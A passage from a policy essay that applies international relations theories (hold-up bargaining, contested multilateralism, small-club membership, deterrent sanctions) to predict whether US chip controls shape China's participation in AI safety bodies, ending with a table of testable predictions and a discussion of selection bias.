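*Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector, 2016) explains China's behaviour by its outside options and by whether the regime can work without China.

"Invest, Hold Up, or Accept? China in Multilateral Governance" predicts that China will invest in a regime if its outside options are poor. If its options are good and others can run the regime without it, China would accept the regime and let them do the work. If its options are good and the regime can't work without China, it would threaten to withhold support until it gets concessions, a tactic called hold-up.

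Their book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), applies the theory to four issues. In Central Asia, China moved from accepting the existing order to investing in it. In financial governance it moved from acceptance to hold-up, and in climate talks from hold-up to investment. It mostly accepted the nuclear weapons regime but invested in dealing with the North Korean issue.

The ozone treaty is a useful test of the book's theory because it is not one of the four main cases. The treaty needed China, which could make its own CFCs, so the theory predicts hold-up. China did refuse to join until richer countries offered money.

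For AI, the prediction depends on whether the chip controls work. If they leave China far behind, it has poor alternatives to shared rules and can be expected to invest in them. If China stays close to the frontier, it has good alternatives, and no serious limit on advanced models can work without it, so it can be expected to hold out for concessions such as chips. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small, so China is more likely to hold out today.

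Yet China accepted the incident channel in September 2026 without getting looser controls. The channel may have required too little of China to be worth bargaining over. Washington's alternatives may matter too, since the theory concerns the balance of options on both sides, according to the Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020). China gains little leverage by threatening to withhold safety cooperation if Washington doesn't badly want it, and Trump opposes strong AI rules.

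The theory is hard to refute because researchers have to judge how good a state's options were, often after they know what it did. A few issues involving one country also can't show how often the theory would fail.

### When a dissatisfied state founds a rival

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) studies what happens when states use one international body to challenge another. They may create a new body or move an issue to an existing one, as rich countries did when they took patent rules from a UN agency to the world trade talks.

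In one account, a challenge to an institution starts with a group of states that is unhappy with it and cannot change it from within. Unless the group has a workable alternative, the institution carries on as before. If the alternative is credible and nobody can veto reform, the institution usually adapts. A challenge becomes possible when other members doubt the group's threat to use the alternative, or when someone blocks reform.

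In 2009, for example, Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the older International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels. The United States resisted at first. By January 2013 the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members. A rival body can end up with most of the members of the one it challenged. The older agency also seems to have become more positive about renewable energy.

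China meets most of these conditions for founding a rival to the AI safety institute network. It has no vote there, it can pay for an alternative, and the United States could resist its entry. But Morse and Keohane count a new body as a challenge only if its rules or practices conflict with the existing body's or significantly modify them. WAICO has no rules on model testing, so it does not yet count as a challenge to the network.

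Morse and Keohane write that they offer neither an explanation nor a systematic test. They chose cases in which a challenge took place, and developed countries led every challenge. The cases show that setting up rival bodies is common and that the United States does it too, but not how often an excluded state does nothing.

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy adds a reason why rival bodies appear in some fields more than others, using statistics and case studies of bodies that include the IMF, the World Bank, the League of Nations and ICANN, which manages internet addresses. Many donors can finance a road, so a dissatisfied member of a development bank can easily go elsewhere. Stopping a financial crisis takes a lot of money at short notice and oversight of many countries, so the IMF has fewer competitors. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions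 evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy concludes that institutions in competitive fields adjust or collapse as members leave, while others can resist change and still matter.

Training officials in AI resembles development aid in that any rich country can offer it. Lipscy's theory would therefore predict competition in training, which is mainly what WAICO offers. Testing methods are also fairly easy to duplicate. Incident notification between the United States and China is not easy to duplicate, because no third country can report an American company's accident on Washington's behalf. If the theory is right, China has more reason to build rival bodies for training and testing than for notification, with or without chip controls.

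A state can also build rival bodies without withdrawing from existing ones. Brookings' *China's emerging institutional statecraft* (2017) describes China taking a larger part in existing institutions while it built new ones.

### Whether a small club draws others in

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) uses a formal model to study the standards founders set for admission and the order and speed with which they let other states in. The model supports starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others as their preferences move closer. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not show how often real organisations behave this way.

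In a hypothetical example, five states want a safety rule with a strictness of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively. If all five decide together by majority vote, they settle on 6. If the three states that want the strictest rules start alone, they settle on 8. The other two may join later because membership is valuable. If changing the rule then takes four votes out of five, it stays at 8, because only three members want to lower it. Under simple majority voting it would fall to 6, so the founders need a voting rule that protects their agreement.

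This works only if the two reluctant states eventually join. Suppose they form their own club instead, with a strictness of 3. The average across all five states is still 6, the same as if they had all started together, but the loosest rule is 3. If a single careless developer could cause the harm, the loosest rule may matter more than the average, and in that case the small club would have made its members stricter without making the world safer.

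Older agreements have had mixed success in drawing in major powers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven governments to 48, including China. In the 1990s, supporters of a landmine ban, frustrated with weak existing rules, negotiated a much stricter treaty outside them. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could offer members a say over a valuable trade, whereas the landmine treaty required military powers to give up a weapon for little in return.

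Davis and the small-club model also assume different reasons for keeping a state out. In the model, members exclude a state because it wants weaker rules, and it can join once it accepts stronger ones, whereas Davis's account allows that members may refuse a rival even if it would comply. A rival that expects refusal has little reason to meet the entry standard. The institute network could make the small-club strategy more plausible by publishing a testing standard and promising observer status to any national institute that meets it, including China's.

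### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of American sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. Over the same period, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, which makes their record look misleadingly poor if one counts only the countries that faced them.

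Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun one since. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb after the US sanctions policy began. He also uses Taiwan and Pakistan to show that a credible threat of sanctions can halt an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

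Suppose the threat of sanctions persuades eight of ten governments not to start a programme. The two that go ahead are probably the most determined, and sanctions fail to stop them. Anyone who studies only the sanctions Washington imposed will find two failures and no successes, even though the threat prevented eight programmes.

After 1980, more countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Cold War ended. Those changes affected states whether or not they depended on Washington, so the link with dependence supports Miller's case, but it doesn't rule out every other cause.

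His findings suggest that chip controls will do little to halt China's AI development, which was well under way before October 2022. China is also reducing its dependence on American chips. Washington never threatened to cut off China's chips if it refused a particular safety norm, so China had no such threat to avoid by cooperating.

The same approach might work better on countries that are only now planning large data centres and need American chips for them. Washington could tell them in advance which safety failures would lead to a loss of access.

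Once a restriction is in place, promises of relief matter as much as threats. Miller (2019) recommends that relief be prompt and meaningful, and that governments put non-proliferation ahead of other disputes instead of demanding better behaviour on many issues at once. An academic roundtable published by ISSF notes that it is tempting for a president to abandon a predecessor's commitment, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. If the United States offered China chips in exchange for safety commitments, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the next president would keep the bargain.

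### Different predictions for China

The table applies each body of research to China and gives an observation that would count against it.

| Research | What it predicts for China | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Davis; Davis and Pratt | Stays outside US-led bodies while the rivalry lasts, whatever happens to chips | The institute network admits China soon after Washington lifts the controls |
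| Kastner and colleagues | Demands concessions before accepting costly limits, if it stays near the frontier | China accepts a costly limit and gets nothing in return |
| Morse and Keohane | Could found a rival testing body if others block its entry | The network refuses reform, and China has the means to build a rival but never does |
| Lipscy | Builds rivals in training and testing more than in notification | WAICO sets up an incident system that replaces the US–China channel |
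| Downs and colleagues | Joins later on the founders' terms, if membership becomes valuable enough | The network offers China valuable terms, and China still prefers its own body |
| Miller | Keeps developing AI despite the controls | China halts advanced development to regain chips |

Several of these could be right at once. China could stay out of the institute network, demand concessions before accepting limits on its models, and still use the incident channel.

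The research gives little support to the idea that chip denial by itself decides whether China takes part. In most of these accounts, denial matters through its effect on other factors, such as the value of China's alternatives. The exception is its symbolic effect. If Chinese leaders treat the controls as proof of hostility, the controls could deepen the rivalry that Davis finds so important, although her data on alliances cannot measure this.

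### The selection problem

Comparing states that were denied a technology with states that received it can mislead, because governments do not choose at random whom to exclude. Suppose the United States sells a technology to ten allies and denies it to ten rivals, and nine of the allies but only four of the rivals join a safety agreement. The comparison would suggest that denial cut participation by 50 percentage points, even if only four rivals would have joined with full access and denial had no effect. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to know how many rivals would have joined with access, which nobody can observe directly.

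Researchers also study existing organisations more than agreements that were never reached. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused, and the plan failed. A dataset of memberships would omit this case. If exclusion sometimes prevents a regime from forming, studies of existing regimes will underestimate the harm it does. The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb anyway, so this example does not settle how large that harm is.

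The older cases have a similar weakness. All four regimes survived, and China entered several of them while it was joining international institutions broadly. By 2005 it had joined most of the major ones it once opposed (Carnegie Endowment, 2016), so almost any regime from those years would show China overcoming its objections. A more confident China that can found its own bodies may not repeat that pattern.

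Miller's work shows the bias running in the other direction. A study of only China and India, which built nuclear weapons despite exclusion, would make denial look useless. It would miss South Korea and Taiwan, which started programmes but gave them up under American pressure.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure whether chip controls changed China's participation in AI safety norms. No one seems to have tested these theories of membership statistically on AI bodies either, which are few and very new.

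The Entity List would be the easiest place to look for an effect of exclusion on participation. If foreign laboratories avoid listed Chinese partners, joint safety research could shrink without anyone in China deciding to withdraw.

Researchers could test this by counting each Chinese institute's joint safety papers and testing exercises with foreigners before and after Washington added it to the list, and comparing the change with that at similar unlisted institutes. Washington has listed institutes at different times, which makes this comparison possible. It tends to list institutes that it links to the military, and foreigners might have avoided those anyway, but that explanation would be less likely if joint work fell only after the listing.
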